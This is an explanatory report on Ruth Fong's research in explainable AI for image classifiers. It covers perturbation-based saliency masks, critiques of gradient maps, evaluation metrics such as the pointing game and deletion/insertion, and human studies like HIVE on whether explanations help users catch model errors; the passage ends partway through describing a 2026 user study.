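# Ruth Fong on what explainable AI can and cannot deliver

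## Ruth Fong's work and what she asks of an explanation

Ruth Fong is a computer scientist at Princeton University who works on explainable AI, which tries to tell people why an automated system gave a particular output. She studied at Harvard, then went to Oxford as a Rhodes Scholar and wrote her doctorate there under Andrea Vedaldi. Together they developed some of the heatmaps that researchers use to explain image-recognition systems. She joined Princeton's teaching faculty in July 2021, and Princeton Engineering's *Ruth Fong* lists her as a lecturer in computer science. Schwarz (2022) reports in *Ruth Fong*, a profile for the department, that the post leaves time for research, and Fong runs a small group called the Looking Glass Lab. She wrote most of her Princeton papers on explanation with Olga Russakovsky, and Sunnie S. Y. Kim or Vikram V. Ramaswamy usually led them, so her thesis and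 talks are a better guide to her own views.

### Classifiers and the ways of explaining them

An image classifier is a program that scores a picture against each category on a fixed list. ImageNet, the collection of photographs that researchers most often use to train and test classifiers, has 1,000 categories, many of them animal breeds. Nobody writes rules for telling the categories apart. The program is usually a convolutional neural network, a stack of layers joined by millions of adjustable numbers called weights. Training consists of giving it labelled pictures and repeatedly adjusting the weights to raise the probability of the right label. In an illustration from Fong's 2020 tutorial talk, *Understanding Deep Neural Networks*, the probability of "sheepdog" for one photograph rises from 10% to 33% to 95%. Researchers can inspect every weight in the finished network, but it is hard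 to make sense of millions of them.

Explanations of a classifier's output take several forms. A heatmap, or saliency map, colours the parts of the photograph that, by some calculation, mattered most to the output. A prototype-based explanation matches parts of the photograph to example patches from the training pictures, so that a bird's wing appears next to a similar wing from a known species. A concept-based explanation uses named attributes, usually with a weight for each. Fong's talk *Directions in Interpretability* (2023) has a toy example in which the score for "sheepdog" is 1.2 × fur + 0.7 × paw − 0.6 × tree. A picture with fur and a paw scores 1.9, and a tree in the background lowers the score to 1.3. A counterfactual explanation addresses why the model produced one label instead of a specific alternative, such as "cardinal" instead of "summer tanager".

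Any of these can be post-hoc, meaning that it explains a model that has already been trained and was not designed to be explained. A model can instead be interpretable by design, so that its own steps serve as the explanation. For example, it might first detect fur and paws and then compute its answer from those detections alone. In her doctoral thesis, *Understanding Convolutional Neural Networks*, Fong (2020) distinguishes such models from systems that merely output an explanation alongside each prediction. Those explanations can be fluent but have little to do with how the system made the prediction.

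### Why she wants explanations at all

Fong's *Directions in Interpretability* (2022), an earlier version of the 2023 talk, defines interpretability as "research focused on explaining complex AI systems in a human-interpretable way". This definition is a bit circular, and it doesn't specify which humans must be able to understand the explanation. An engineer can understand explanations that a birdwatcher can't, and Fong later studied this gap.

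Both versions of the talk name science, trust and learning as the reasons for the research, and the thesis explains each one. The scientific motive resembles a biologist's wish to understand an organism, and Fong places her own doctoral work in this category. Learning means that people gain skills from machines, as chess and Go players do when they study the games of programs that beat them.

Of the three motives for explanation, trust worries Fong most. A producer wants customers to believe that a product will behave well, and an explanation can create that belief without being accurate. Her example is an experienced doctor who gives a patient a short, clear reason for a treatment. The reason may leave out much of what the doctor weighed, because it is meant to persuade the patient that the advice is sound. Fong calls this an "apparent tension" between how easy an explanation is to understand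 and how faithful it is, and thinks it arises for the other two motives as well.

Fong also wants trust in a model to come from inspecting it. In an interview with Senna Aldoubosh for *Brains, Black Holes, and Beyond*, a Princeton podcast, she said that for uses like medicine and self-driving cars, people can't just take someone's word that a model is good enough: "We want to be able to audit them."

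In *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, a report on how AI developers could support their claims with evidence, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2020) describe how explanations might help an auditor. Fong is tenth in a list of several dozen authors. If a heatmap shows that a model labels a picture "wolf" because of the snow behind the animal, the auditor can expect mistakes on other snowy pictures, including ones nobody has tried yet. The report predicts that interpretability will become a key part of audits wherever a system can harm people's rights or welfare, and that some uses will go ahead only if auditors can get an adequate sense of the model's behaviour. It notes that finance already works this way.

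In the same pages, Brundage and colleagues are fairly restrained about the method. They allow that a long record of good performance can sometimes stand in for an explanation, and that explaining a model may reduce privacy. They ask that a method give its user enough insight and be faithful to the model. Faithfulness is hard to check because anyone who could reliably anticipate what the model would do in all circumstances wouldn't need the explanation. They warn that careless use could serve "unjustified trust".

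Only its lead authors vouched for the whole report, so it is weak evidence for Fong's own opinions. But she also asks for audits in her thesis, from later the same year. Her added reason is that researchers in the field have close ties to companies that profit from AI, and she expects that they will sometimes fall short in testing their own models.

### An explanation as a rule that can fail

The auditor's inference about snow is useful because it predicts something. In *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, Fong and Vedaldi (2017) define an explanation as a rule that predicts how the model will respond to certain inputs. The explanation's faithfulness depends on how often those predictions are wrong.

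An explanation can be a rule such as "rotating the picture by up to 15 degrees leaves the classifier's answer unchanged". We can test this rule by rotating 100 pictures, each by some angle within the limit, and comparing the classifier's answers before and after. If the answer changes in 10 cases, the rule's error is 10/100 = 0.1. In symbols, the error is L = E[1 − δ], where δ is 1 when the rule holds and 0 when it fails, and E is the average over pictures. A lower error means a more faithful explanation.

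But a rule can easily have a low error without being useful. The rule "rotating the picture by 0 degrees leaves the answer unchanged" never fails, but it is worthless. Fong and Vedaldi also consider the rule that a robin classifier answers "robin" exactly when the picture shows a robin. Its error is the classifier's ordinary error rate, and it is informative only to someone who doesn't know what the classifier is for.

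So they want explanations to be informative as well as faithful. Their procedure picks the candidate rule with the lowest total of error plus a penalty, and for rotations the penalty shrinks as the permitted angle grows. In an invented example, each degree lowers the penalty by 0.01, and a 45-degree version of the rule fails 60 times in 100. The total is then 0 for the 0-degree rule, 0.10 − 0.15 = −0.05 for the 15-degree rule, and 0.60 − 0.45 = 0.15 for the 45-degree rule, so the procedure picks the 15-degree rule. If each degree lowers the penalty by only 0.005, the 15-degree rule's total is 0.10 − 0.075 = 0.025, and the procedure picks the empty 0-degree rule instead. The classifier's behaviour determines how often each rule fails, but a person still has to decide how much error to accept in exchange for a more informative rule.

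The error also depends on the choice of test pictures. A rule about rotation will do better on photographs of oranges than on photographs of street signs, so an error of 0.1 means little unless one knows which hundred pictures were used. Fong and Vedaldi acknowledge that their measure presupposes some distribution of images. They also say that the meaning of an explanation depends largely on what it means to vary the input, which is especially important when the variation is blurring part of a photograph instead of turning it.

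Under this definition, an explanation can be tested and shown to be false. One slide of the 2020 tutorial reads, "An explanation should be falsifiable." In the thesis, Fong uses this requirement to argue for methods that edit the image. If a heatmap marks the region whose removal most lowers the model's score, anyone can check it by comparing the score after removing that region with the score after removing a different one. Many other heatmaps are made by passing a signal back through the layers of the network, and it is often unclear what exactly a bright patch in one of them is supposed to show.

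### Faithful or merely plausible

The doctor's short answer has what Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call "plausibility", meaning that it convinces people. They use "faithfulness" for how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process. An explanation can have either without the other. Their example is a separate text generator that learns from human-written explanations and then supplies reasons for another model's decisions. Its reasons will tend to sound right, but nothing in the set-up makes them true. They think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case where explanations have legal consequences. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) goes further and treats the pursuit of plausibility in AI explanations as an ethical issue, on the grounds that persuasion is a goal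 of whoever gives the explanation, not a merit of the explanation itself.

Fong uses slightly different terms. Her thesis sets faithfulness against interpretability, in the sense of being easy to understand, and Princeton University's page on her work describes a 2023 paper with Ramaswamy, Kim and Russakovsky that trades faithfulness off against "understandability". An explanation can be easy to understand without being convincing, but the danger is the same in both cases, because people judge an explanation by how it reads or looks, which is a poor guide to whether it is true of the model.

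One photograph in the 2017 paper shows a jar of chocolate sauce and a spoon, and the classifier correctly labels it "chocolate sauce". Fong and Vedaldi used a computer to search for the smallest region that would make the score for that label collapse when blurred. The mask marked the spoon, even though the sauce is in the jar. When they altered the picture by hand, disturbing the spoon lowered the score more than disturbing the jar did. A heatmap centred on the jar would have looked more plausible, but it would have been wrong about which object affected the score more.

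They guess that this happens because ImageNet's pictures of chocolate sauce contain more spoons than jars. That appeared true when they looked through some of the images, but they report no count, and the example is a single photograph. The result about the spoon is better supported than their explanation of its cause.

The same paper also gives the opposite case. For a photograph of a truck, a competing method produced a heatmap that highlighted the back bumper, a sensible part to highlight. But when Fong and Vedaldi disturbed the bumper, the score for "truck" rose from 0.717 to 0.850. A defender of the competing method could fairly reply that it made no prediction about disturbing the bumper. Fong objects to this because a method that makes no predictions can't fail a test.

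By the standard of Jacovi and Goldberg, who ask about the model's reasoning process, a spoon mask that passes the test is only a beginning. It identifies a region that matters but doesn't show how the network gets from a spoon to "chocolate sauce". Fong and Vedaldi distinguish what a model does from how it does it, and say that they mostly address the first. Two networks that gave identical answers to every picture would satisfy exactly the same rules, however different they were inside. Knowing what the model does may be enough for the auditor worried about snow, whose concern is future outputs. Someone with the scientific motive would want more, so about a third of Fong's thesis is about the inside of the network.

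### From designing heatmaps to studying their readers

Three of Fong's talks, from June 2020, June 2022 and March 2023, show how her priorities changed. In the 2020 tutorial, she spends the most time on attribution, which means finding which parts of an input are responsible for a model's output, and she explains the design of her two methods in mathematical detail. In the section on evaluation, she covers only automatic tests, none of which involves a person trying to use a heatmap for something. The tests check whether the heatmap lands on the labelled object, whether it changes when one asks about a different category, and whether it changes when someone alters the model's weights.

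By 2022 Fong is taking a much wider view. She describes the first decade of interpretability research, from 2012, as mostly concerned with understanding and approximating convolutional networks, and proposes two "directions for the next decade". One is to develop methods for other kinds of system, such as generative models and models that learn without labels. The other is to "center humans throughout the development process". This means designing methods with the people who have a stake in them, measuring whether people can understand and use the results, and packaging the tools for others to use. The first item in her programme is a move from automated to human-centred evaluation, based on HIVE, a set of experiments on whether explanations help people catch a model's errors.

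The 2023 talk repeats both directions word for word but changes the topics under them. An item on models that learn without labels is replaced by a move from interpretability for machine-learning researchers to interpretability for users, based on interviews with people who use a bird-identification app. The section on concepts presented a new method for building concept-based explanations in 2022, with the lesson that people should be realistic about "the benefits and limitations" of a method. In 2023 it presents a study of what goes wrong with such explanations, and the lesson mentions only the limitations.

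Fong's later talks differ from her 2020 talk in how they judge an explanation. The 2020 talk uses automatic checks on the heatmap, while the later ones rely mostly on people with a task to do. Some of the later themes were already present in 2020. That year's tutorial has a long section on how concepts are spread across a network's internal units, and Princeton University's page lists a 2020 paper by Iro Laina, Fong and Vedaldi that introduced two measures based on human judgement. The 2022 talk was part of a tutorial on human-centred AI, where one would expect a speaker to put humans first, but Fong kept that emphasis in 2023 at a general workshop on explainability.

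Faithfulness remained one of Fong's concerns throughout. In her 2023 summary of the concerns about explanations, she lists "not faithful" first, followed by explanations being hard to digest and leading people to trust an AI too much.

Her more recent publications continue the work with users on a smaller scale. *Interactivity x Explainability* (Panigrahi, Kim and colleagues, 2025), which Fong co-authored, studies how interactive features could improve explanations of computer vision models. The newest publication on Princeton University's list of her work, from February 2026, examines how students in an undergraduate machine-learning course use generative AI and what they learn.

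## What saliency maps can and cannot show

In 2014 Karen Simonyan, Andrea Vedaldi (Fong's supervisor) and Andrew Zisserman proposed one of the earliest saliency maps for neural networks. It shades each pixel by its gradient, the rate at which the class score changes when the pixel's value changes slightly. A single backward pass through the network produces the whole map. Three years later Fong and Vedaldi pointed out that this interpretation of the gradient fails for a very simple model.

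### The trouble with gradient maps

A linear model multiplies each pixel by a fixed weight and adds up the results: f(x) = w·x + b, where x is the list of pixel values, w the list of weights and b a constant. Its gradient is w for every image. Suppose there are two pixels, with weights w = (3, 1). The weighted sum w·x is 5 for the image (0, 5), all from the second pixel, and 12 for the image (4, 0), all from the first. Both images have the same gradient map, (3, 1), so the map for (0, 5) has its higher value at the first pixel, even though that pixel contributed nothing to the sum.

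The gradient describes the effect of small changes in any direction, but a reader of a saliency map usually wants to know what would happen if part of the picture were missing. If deleting a pixel means multiplying it by a number that falls from 1 to 0, the relevant quantity is the gradient times the pixel's value. This is (0, 5) for the first image and (12, 0) for the second, which are the points each pixel contributed. The problem is smaller in a deep network because the gradient varies from image to image. Fong and Vedaldi still think the problem can explain why gradient maps look diffuse, with strong responses where the picture contains nothing relevant.

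This repair assumes that deleting a pixel sets it to zero. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) prove that for linear models, gradient times input gives the best possible ranking of pixels under that assumption, but the plain gradient is best if deletion means adding random noise. In the image (0, 5), the gradient map ranks the first pixel higher. This is correct for noise, which moves the score three times as much when added to the first pixel as when added to the second, but wrong for setting pixels to zero, because the first pixel is already zero.

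### Learning what to blur

Other researchers had already covered fixed patches of a photograph and recorded how far the score fell, but this only tests shapes and sizes picked in advance. Fong and Vedaldi had the computer search for the shape instead.

Their method gives every pixel a mask value between 0 and 1, where 1 leaves the pixel alone and 0 blurs it fully. The search starts from a small circle in the middle of the picture, just large enough to remove 99% of the score that full blurring would remove. The network scores the partly blurred picture, the computer works out how to change each mask value so as to improve the result, and the cycle repeats 300 times. The search looks for the mask m that minimises

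λ‖1 − m‖₁ + f_c(Φ(x₀; m)).

Here x₀ is the photograph, Φ(x₀; m) is the photograph after blurring, and f_c is the network's score for class c. The term ‖1 − m‖₁ is the total amount of blurring, and λ is the penalty for each unit of it. In an invented example, the score starts at 0.90. One mask blurs 10% of the picture and lowers the score to 0.05, and another blurs 30% and lowers it to 0.01. If the penalty is 0.01 per percentage point, the score plus the penalty is 0.15 for the first mask and 0.31 for the second, so the first is better because its total is lower.

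Fong and Vedaldi call this the "deletion game". They also describe a "preservation game", in which the computer looks for the smallest region that keeps the score high when everything else is blurred.

Researchers can test general claims about a classifier by comparing its saliency maps across many photographs. Fong and Vedaldi noticed that animals' faces seemed to matter more than their feet, so they compared the maps at labelled eyes and feet in 3,558 photographs. The eyes mattered more on average in all 76 animal classes, by a wide margin for tigers but only slightly for bison.

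The search can also find a mask that lowers the score by fooling the network instead of removing the evidence. Small, carefully structured changes to a picture can make a network give a nonsensical answer, and a mask can introduce such changes. In one photograph, the mask lowered the score by drawing intricate swirls along the rim of a cup. In another, it did so by putting sharp-edged shapes in the sky while leaving a pole in place. Filling the masked area with flat colour or noise causes this problem more easily than blurring it, because those fills create sharp contrasts.

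Fong and Vedaldi used several remedies:

- **Jitter:** they shift the picture by a few random pixels at each step, so a pattern that works only in one exact position gains nothing.
- **Smoothness:** they add a penalty for abrupt differences between neighbouring mask values.
- **Low resolution:** they learn the mask on a 28 × 28 grid and enlarge it, which makes it too coarse for fine patterns.

To check the result, Fong and Vedaldi reduced the masks to plain cut-outs and applied them to 5,000 photographs. Scores fell quickly whether they filled the cut-outs with blur, noise or a flat colour, even though they had learned the masks with blur alone. This is good evidence that the masks mostly mark real regions. However, the method did poorly on very small objects, which they attribute to the penalties on size and roughness.

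### Fixing the mask's size

In the invented example, the small mask won because the penalty was 0.01 for each percentage point of blurring. With a penalty of 0.001, the totals become 0.06 and 0.04, and the large mask wins, so the explanation changes even though the network hasn't. Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi (2019) make this objection to the 2017 method in *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks*. Score, area and smoothness are "not commensurate", so nobody can say how much score a given amount of area is worth, and there is no clear way to compare masks produced with different penalties.

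Fong and colleagues therefore choose the area first. For a given size, say 10% of the picture, the computer looks for the smooth mask that keeps the score highest. To enforce the size, it sorts the mask's values and compares them with a target list. For a ten-pixel picture and an area of 20%, the target is eight zeros followed by two ones, and the computer heavily penalizes any departure from it. The way the computer draws the mask makes it smooth, so smoothness needs no separate penalty. They repeat the search at six sizes from 5% to 80% and pick the smallest mask that keeps the score at least as high as the untouched photograph's.

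They call that mask an extremal perturbation. No smaller smooth region should reach the same score, but that holds only if the search found the best mask at each size, which a step-by-step search of this kind can't guarantee.

For a photograph of a porcupine, they plotted the score against the area kept. Keeping about 15% of the picture gave a higher score than keeping all of it. The background may have counted against "porcupine", or a sharp animal against a blurred background may be an unusually strong stimulus. In her 2020 tutorial, Fong said that suppressing the background "may overdrive the network". Either way, a region that is enough for the full score did not necessarily produce the score in the original photograph.

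In 98.45% of the ImageNet photographs tested, the score rose steadily with mask area up to the size at which the mask matches the full picture. The smallest masks often picked out a telling detail, such as an elephant's tusk or the fretboard of a banjo.

The 2019 method removed the awkward weighting factors, but a person still has to decide how strongly to blur the image, how smooth the mask must be, and what score is sufficient.

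### Maps that barely change with the class

A heatmap for "corgi" ought to differ from a heatmap of the same photograph for "black widow spider". Rebuffi, Fong and colleagues (2020) tested this in *There and Back Again*. They made two maps of each of 1,000 ImageNet photographs, one photograph per class. One map was for the class the network rated most likely, and the other was for the class it rated least likely. They computed the correlation between the two maps, where 1 means both rank the pixels identically, 0 means the rankings are unrelated, and −1 means one ranking reverses the other. They wanted values near 0, since the least likely class isn't in the picture and its map should be uninformative.

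Two well-known methods, guided backpropagation and excitation backpropagation, scored close to 1 at every layer. Guided backpropagation is a variant of the gradient map that discards negative signals on the way back and produces crisper pictures. Excitation backpropagation passes back a probability-like signal instead. Both methods' maps are nearly useless for explaining why the network preferred one class to another. A contrastive version of excitation backpropagation scored closest to 0.

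Some methods, including gradient times input, had negative values. Rebuffi and colleagues explain that these methods add up evidence for and against a class, and that the network has learned to treat the two classes as opposites. If so, a negative value also suggests that the map depends on the class, and distance from 0 is a poor way to rank the methods.

Grad-CAM, another method with negative values, fails in a different way. It weights the grid of responses from each detector in a layer, then adds the grids together. Each detector's weight is its gradient averaged over the whole picture, so it is the same at every position. This works at the last convolutional layer, where the detectors distinguish between classes. At an earlier layer, a detector may respond to both cats and dogs, and the averaging removes the information that could separate them. In one network, Grad-CAM located objects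 correctly 90.3% of the time at the last layer, but at most layers it did worse than always pointing at the middle of the picture.

### Does the heatmap land on the object?

Those figures for Grad-CAM come from the pointing game, a proxy metric that needs only photographs with labelled objects. A heatmap scores a hit if its brightest point lies on the object. Using this as a proxy means assuming that a good classifier relies on the object, so a good explanation must mark it. Scores also depend partly on where photographers place objects. On PASCAL VOC, a standard collection of labelled photographs, always pointing at the centre scores 69.6% without using any model.

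Fong and Vedaldi's 2017 method did badly on this test. On COCO, a harder collection, it scored 37.5%, compared with 51.0% for contrastive excitation backpropagation and 27.9% for always choosing the centre of the picture. They had expected a poor result because their method looks for a minimal or spurious cue, which may not be on the object. For example, highlighting the spoon in the chocolate-sauce photograph could count as a miss even though the network relied on the spoon.

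The 2019 method scored 51.5% on COCO and 88.0% on PASCAL VOC, where it beat every rival on one of the two networks tested. The gain over the 2017 method is hard to interpret because the two were tested on different networks. The new masks also had no brightest point, so Fong and colleagues had to create one by adding masks of several sizes and smoothing the sum.

Weak localisation is a similar test. It fits a box around the bright part of the heatmap and checks how well the box overlaps the labelled one. The error rate can depend heavily on the rule for what counts as bright. In the 2017 results, excitation backpropagation had an error rate of 46.1% under one rule and 38.7% under another, while the mask method stayed between 43.1% and 44.0%. The mask method was the best under the first rule but not under the second.

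In 2020, Rebuffi and colleagues still used the pointing game for most of their comparisons, three years after Fong and Vedaldi had explained why a faithful map might score poorly on it. The game relies on labelled objects, which are plentiful, whereas nobody has photographs labelled with what a network actually used.

### Sanity checks and a reply

In 2018 Julius Adebayo and colleagues proposed tests that need no labelled objects. One replaces a trained network's weights with random numbers and makes the heatmap again. If the map looks the same, it can't reveal much about what the network learned. The other compares the map with one from a network trained on shuffled labels. An edge detector would fail both, since it outlines the shapes in any photograph without using the model.

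*Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) reports that only two of the methods tested fully passed. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) reports that guided backpropagation failed. Fong and colleagues ran the random-weights check on their own 2019 method, and its masks changed markedly.

These checks assume that a random network should produce a different map from the trained one. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that whether this holds depends on the images. In a collection of handwritten digits, each image contains only a digit. A random network may well respond to the digit, and a correct map for the trained network would mark it too, so similar maps are not evidence against the method.

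Yona and Greenfeld built tasks in which they knew the right answer. In one, they combined two small photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name only the one from a particular group of classes. Guided backpropagation marked only the espresso for the trained network but both halves of the image for a random network, so it passed the test. The plain gradient also passed.

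The evidence consists of example pictures for two methods, but it is enough to show that a method may fail the check because of the task. It doesn't answer the other criticism of guided backpropagation. As Rebuffi and colleagues found, a map can depend on what the network has learned and still look the same for every class. Yona and Greenfeld agree that nobody should use a method that is independent of the model, but they worry that so many methods can pass a careful version of the check that passing gives no reason to prefer one to another.

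### Deletion, insertion and the current state of testing

Researchers now evaluate most new methods with two tests that Vitali Petsiuk, Abir Das and Kate Saenko introduced in 2018. Deletion removes the pixels that the heatmap ranks as most important first, and the model's score should fall quickly if the map is good. Insertion starts from an empty or blurred picture and restores pixels in the same order, so a good map should make the score rise quickly. Both tests check the map against the model rather than the labelled object, which brings them much closer to Fong's idea of an explanation as a prediction that can fail. Both rely on the assumption that a network's response to a partly erased picture is a fair guide to how it handled the whole one.

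That assumption is doubtful. Picard and colleagues ranked more than 15 methods by deletion and found that the order changed with whatever replaced the missing pixels. Insertion gave a steadier order, but that was because about 80% of the insertion score came from pictures unlike anything the network had trained on. The test therefore mostly rewards maps that quickly make the picture look normal again.

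A more realistic fill doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose a network recognises a husky by the snow behind it. A program that fills gaps plausibly will replace the snow with more snow, so the evidence remains in the picture. Picard and colleagues propose filling the gaps with an image chosen for each network so that the network's last internal layer is zero when it processes that image. This fill is better than the usual ones at removing information without producing strange pictures.

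Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, found the same weakness when they tested heatmaps for a network that classifies breast MRI scans. A lower deletion score is better. When they filled the deleted image patches with black, a random ordering of the patches scored 0.355 and the real methods between 0.346 and 0.358, so the scores barely distinguished the real methods from the random ordering. When they instead blocked the patches inside the network, the random ordering scored 0.512 and Grad-CAM scored 0.336.

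Poolpol and colleagues also made a version of Grad-CAM that averages over all classes, and its score worsened to 0.475. They conclude that part of the advantage of methods like Grad-CAM comes from information about which class is in question. The network was right on only 57% of scans, and they tested a single task, so the ranking of methods may not carry over to other tasks. The sensitivity to the fill is better supported, since Picard and colleagues also found it on ordinary photographs.

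If deletion and insertion are the standard, one can train for them. Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026), in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, trained a second network to produce maps that do well on both. Averaged over four image classifiers, their method scored 0.494 (insertion minus deletion), against 0.294 for the plain gradient and 0.386 for a smooth mask limited to 10% of the image. They acknowledge that the last comparison is a little unfair, because such a mask picks out a region and doesn't rank every pixel.

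Their method also did well on other automatic tests and is fast enough for live use, but it came only fifth on one of the four classifiers. A high score is also encouraging only to someone who already accepts the test. Møller and colleagues acknowledge this in their title and call the verification of such maps "still an open research question".

Other recent work mostly responds by using more tests. *Learn to Rank* (2026) averages its results over black, mean-colour and blurred fills. This makes it harder for a method to score well through a lucky choice of fill, but an average over three doubtful fills may not be sound. *Assessing Representation Semantics Under Language Pretraining in Fine-Grained Classification* (2026) scores heatmaps both by removing patches and by overlap with labelled parts, on the grounds that no single metric captures the quality of an explanation. *Local Additive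 Feature Attribution* (2026) recommends reporting where the metrics disagree, because the method that one metric ranks highest is often ranked lowest by another. Surveys find no agreed standard for saliency maps (Nguyen, Pham and Vo, *xAI-CV*, 2025) or for explainable AI in general (Wan, Gao and colleagues, *A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition*, 2025).

### Using a map to look for failures

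In her 2020 tutorial, Fong advises people who use heatmaps: "Assume a model has failures and use attribution methods to understand them." Looking for failures is a less demanding use of a heatmap than certifying a model. A map that highlights the dog is weak evidence that the network is sound, since guided backpropagation may produce much the same map for any class. If the map highlights a spoon instead, the user has something to check, and a false alarm takes up only a few minutes.

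The advice works best when the failure comes from an object in a particular part of the image. A heatmap can mark a dog's ear but can't show whether the network responded to the ear's shape, its colour or the texture of the fur. When Fel and colleagues tested heatmaps with real users, the maps were good enough to expose a model's biases in simple cases but of little use in complex ones. In *Sparks of Explainability*, a doctoral thesis that Fong helped to examine, Fel (2024) suggests heatmaps' inability to distinguish such features as one possible reason for the disappointing result.

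## Whether explanations help the people who use them

Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021), including Fong, argue in *HIVE* that explanations exist for people, so automatic tests of heatmaps, which leave people out, can't show whether an explanation is useful. To find that out, researchers have to give people a task with a known answer and count how often they get it right. Researchers can also use such a task to compare a heatmap with another kind of explanation, such as a set of prototypes, whereas the usual automatic scores apply only to heatmaps.

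In her 2022 talk, Fong said, "Interpretability should help humans identify and explain model errors." This goal suits an auditor better than a scientist, who may learn a lot from an explanation that no layperson could use. Kim and colleagues left methods that produce such explanations out of their experiments.

Few researchers test their explanations with people. In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) searched a large database and found 18,254 papers on explainable AI. Only 253 mentioned an evaluation with people in their title or abstract, and 128 of those, or 0.7% of the total, had run one. The true share is probably higher, because the search used phrases like "user evaluation" and "human experiment" but didn't cover "user study", a common name for this kind of work. Suh and colleagues reply that even a tenfold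 undercount would bring the share to only 7%. They also cite an earlier survey of 300 papers from leading conferences, in which one in five had tested with users. Some of the 128 tests were weak. Thirteen papers didn't report how many people took part, and many just asked people whether they found the method explainable.

### The HIVE experiments

HIVE consists of 19 studies with 50 participants each. Kim and colleagues recruited the participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and most knew little about machine learning. Each study tested one kind of explanation on one task, using photographs from ImageNet or from CUB, which covers 200 bird species. Few people can tell that many birds apart, and the researchers hid the names of the predicted classes, so participants had to rely on the explanations.

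Kim and colleagues tested Grad-CAM and three methods that are interpretable by design. BagNet scores small patches of the photograph for each class and picks the class with the highest total, and its heatmap shows the patch scores. ProtoPNet compares regions of the photograph with ten example patches for each species. ProtoTree makes a series of yes-or-no decisions, each about whether the photograph contains something like a given patch. The full ProtoTree has 511 decision points and overwhelmed people in a pilot, so participants made only the last two decisions. The researchers also simplified ProtoPNet's explanations, so the results for both methods apply to easier versions than the originals.

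In the agreement task, a participant sees one prediction with its explanation and judges whether the prediction is correct. In the distinction task, the participant sees explanations for four candidate classes and picks the class they think is correct. The true class is always among the four, even when the model chose another. The table gives results for bird photographs, in percent. Guessing would give 50 in the agreement columns and 25 in the distinction columns.

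| Method | Accepted correct predictions | Accepted wrong predictions | Picked true class, model right | Picked true class, model wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 72.4 | 67.2 | 71.2 | 26.4 |
| BagNet | 75.6 | 57.6 | 45.6 | 32.0 |
| ProtoPNet | 73.2 | 53.6 | 54.5 | not tested |
| ProtoTree | 66.0 | 62.8 | 33.8 | not tested |

The Grad-CAM heatmaps helped people little in the agreement task. Suppose a model is right 80 times in 100. At the acceptance rates seen in that task, people would accept about 58 of the 80 correct predictions and 13 of the 20 wrong ones. About 81% of the predictions they accepted would be correct, compared with 80% if they accepted everything. With ProtoPNet, about 85% of accepted predictions would be correct.

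Kim and colleagues describe this as confirmation bias, meaning that people tend to believe a prediction when they see an explanation for it. The agreement task can't show that the explanation caused the belief, because no group judged predictions without one. Such a group would have had no basis for judging, since the class names were hidden. People may also assume that a computer is usually right. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) partly addresses this gap by including a group that saw only the AI's prediction. Groups that also read an explanation from a language model relied on the AI more. Much of the increase came on questions where the AI was wrong, and people's accuracy didn't meaningfully change. The finding is exploratory and concerns text, but it supports the view that the explanations themselves increase misplaced belief.

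The distinction task makes it harder for participants to simply agree with the model, because they must choose among four explanations. People who saw Grad-CAM heatmaps still did no better than guessing when the model was wrong, which is when they most needed help. On ImageNet photographs, their score fell from 51.2% when the model was right to 30.0% when it was wrong. Kim and colleagues list the small samples as a limitation, but 50 participants are enough to support this result. The 26.4% average is uncertain by five or six points either way, far less than the gap between it and 71.2%.

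They also measured how well the Grad-CAM heatmaps located the labelled object, using the pointing game and two related scores. The scores had almost no correlation with participants' confidence in the predictions and no meaningful relationship with their choices in the distinction task. A developer who improves a heatmap's pointing-game score therefore has little reason to expect users to make better decisions.

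Participants wanted explanations anyway. Kim and colleagues asked how accurate a model without explanations would have to be before they would switch to it. On average, people wanted 6.2 percentage points of extra accuracy for low-risk uses such as identifying birds, 8.2 for medium-risk uses such as automatic grocery checkout, and 10.9 for high-risk uses such as self-driving cars. They answered after seeing their own scores on the task, and several had done worse than they expected. Fong's slides describe this as a preference for interpretability over accuracy. That slightly overstates the result, since people would give up the explanations for a large enough gain, and the choice was hypothetical. Giving up ten points of accuracy in a self-driving car would also be unwise if the explanations don't help anyone catch its errors.

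### Useful explanations and faithful ones

HIVE measures whether explanations are useful, and an explanation can be faithful without being useful. Suppose a network mistakes one species of sparrow for another because of the streaks on its breast. A faithful heatmap marks the streaks. To someone who doesn't know sparrows, streaks look like a good reason, so the heatmap makes the wrong answer more convincing. The score of 26.4% is therefore not evidence that Grad-CAM misdescribes the network.

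Another question in HIVE comes closer to testing faithfulness. For the two heatmap methods, Kim and colleagues asked participants which of the four classes the model had chosen, whether or not it was correct. People can answer this only if the explanation contains information about what the model did. When the model was wrong about a bird, people with Grad-CAM heatmaps identified its choice 53.6% of the time, about twice as often as they identified the true class. So the heatmaps contained information about the model, but not the information people needed to correct it.

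But this question doesn't isolate faithfulness either, because a low score can mean that an explanation is unfaithful or that it is faithful and people can't read it. BagNet's heatmap is faithful by construction, since the model predicts the class whose map has the highest total. Participants only had to pick the reddest of four maps, and they did so for 50.4% of the model's correct predictions on birds and 30.0% of its wrong ones. Kim and colleagues suggest that the maps for the leading classes look too similar for people to tell apart.

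To separate these possibilities, researchers have to vary faithfulness and keep everything else the same. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* They simulated an AI with a known rule, which labelled a wiggly line A if it had a peak in one particular stretch and B if it had a valley there. The location of the stretch changed from line to line, and other peaks and valleys made it hard to spot. Each of 200 participants saw lines with a highlighted region and predicted the AI's label, first in 20 practice rounds with feedback and then in 20 test rounds without it. The highlight was in the right place for one group, but for the others it was shifted so that only 85%, 70% or 55% of it covered the stretch that mattered.

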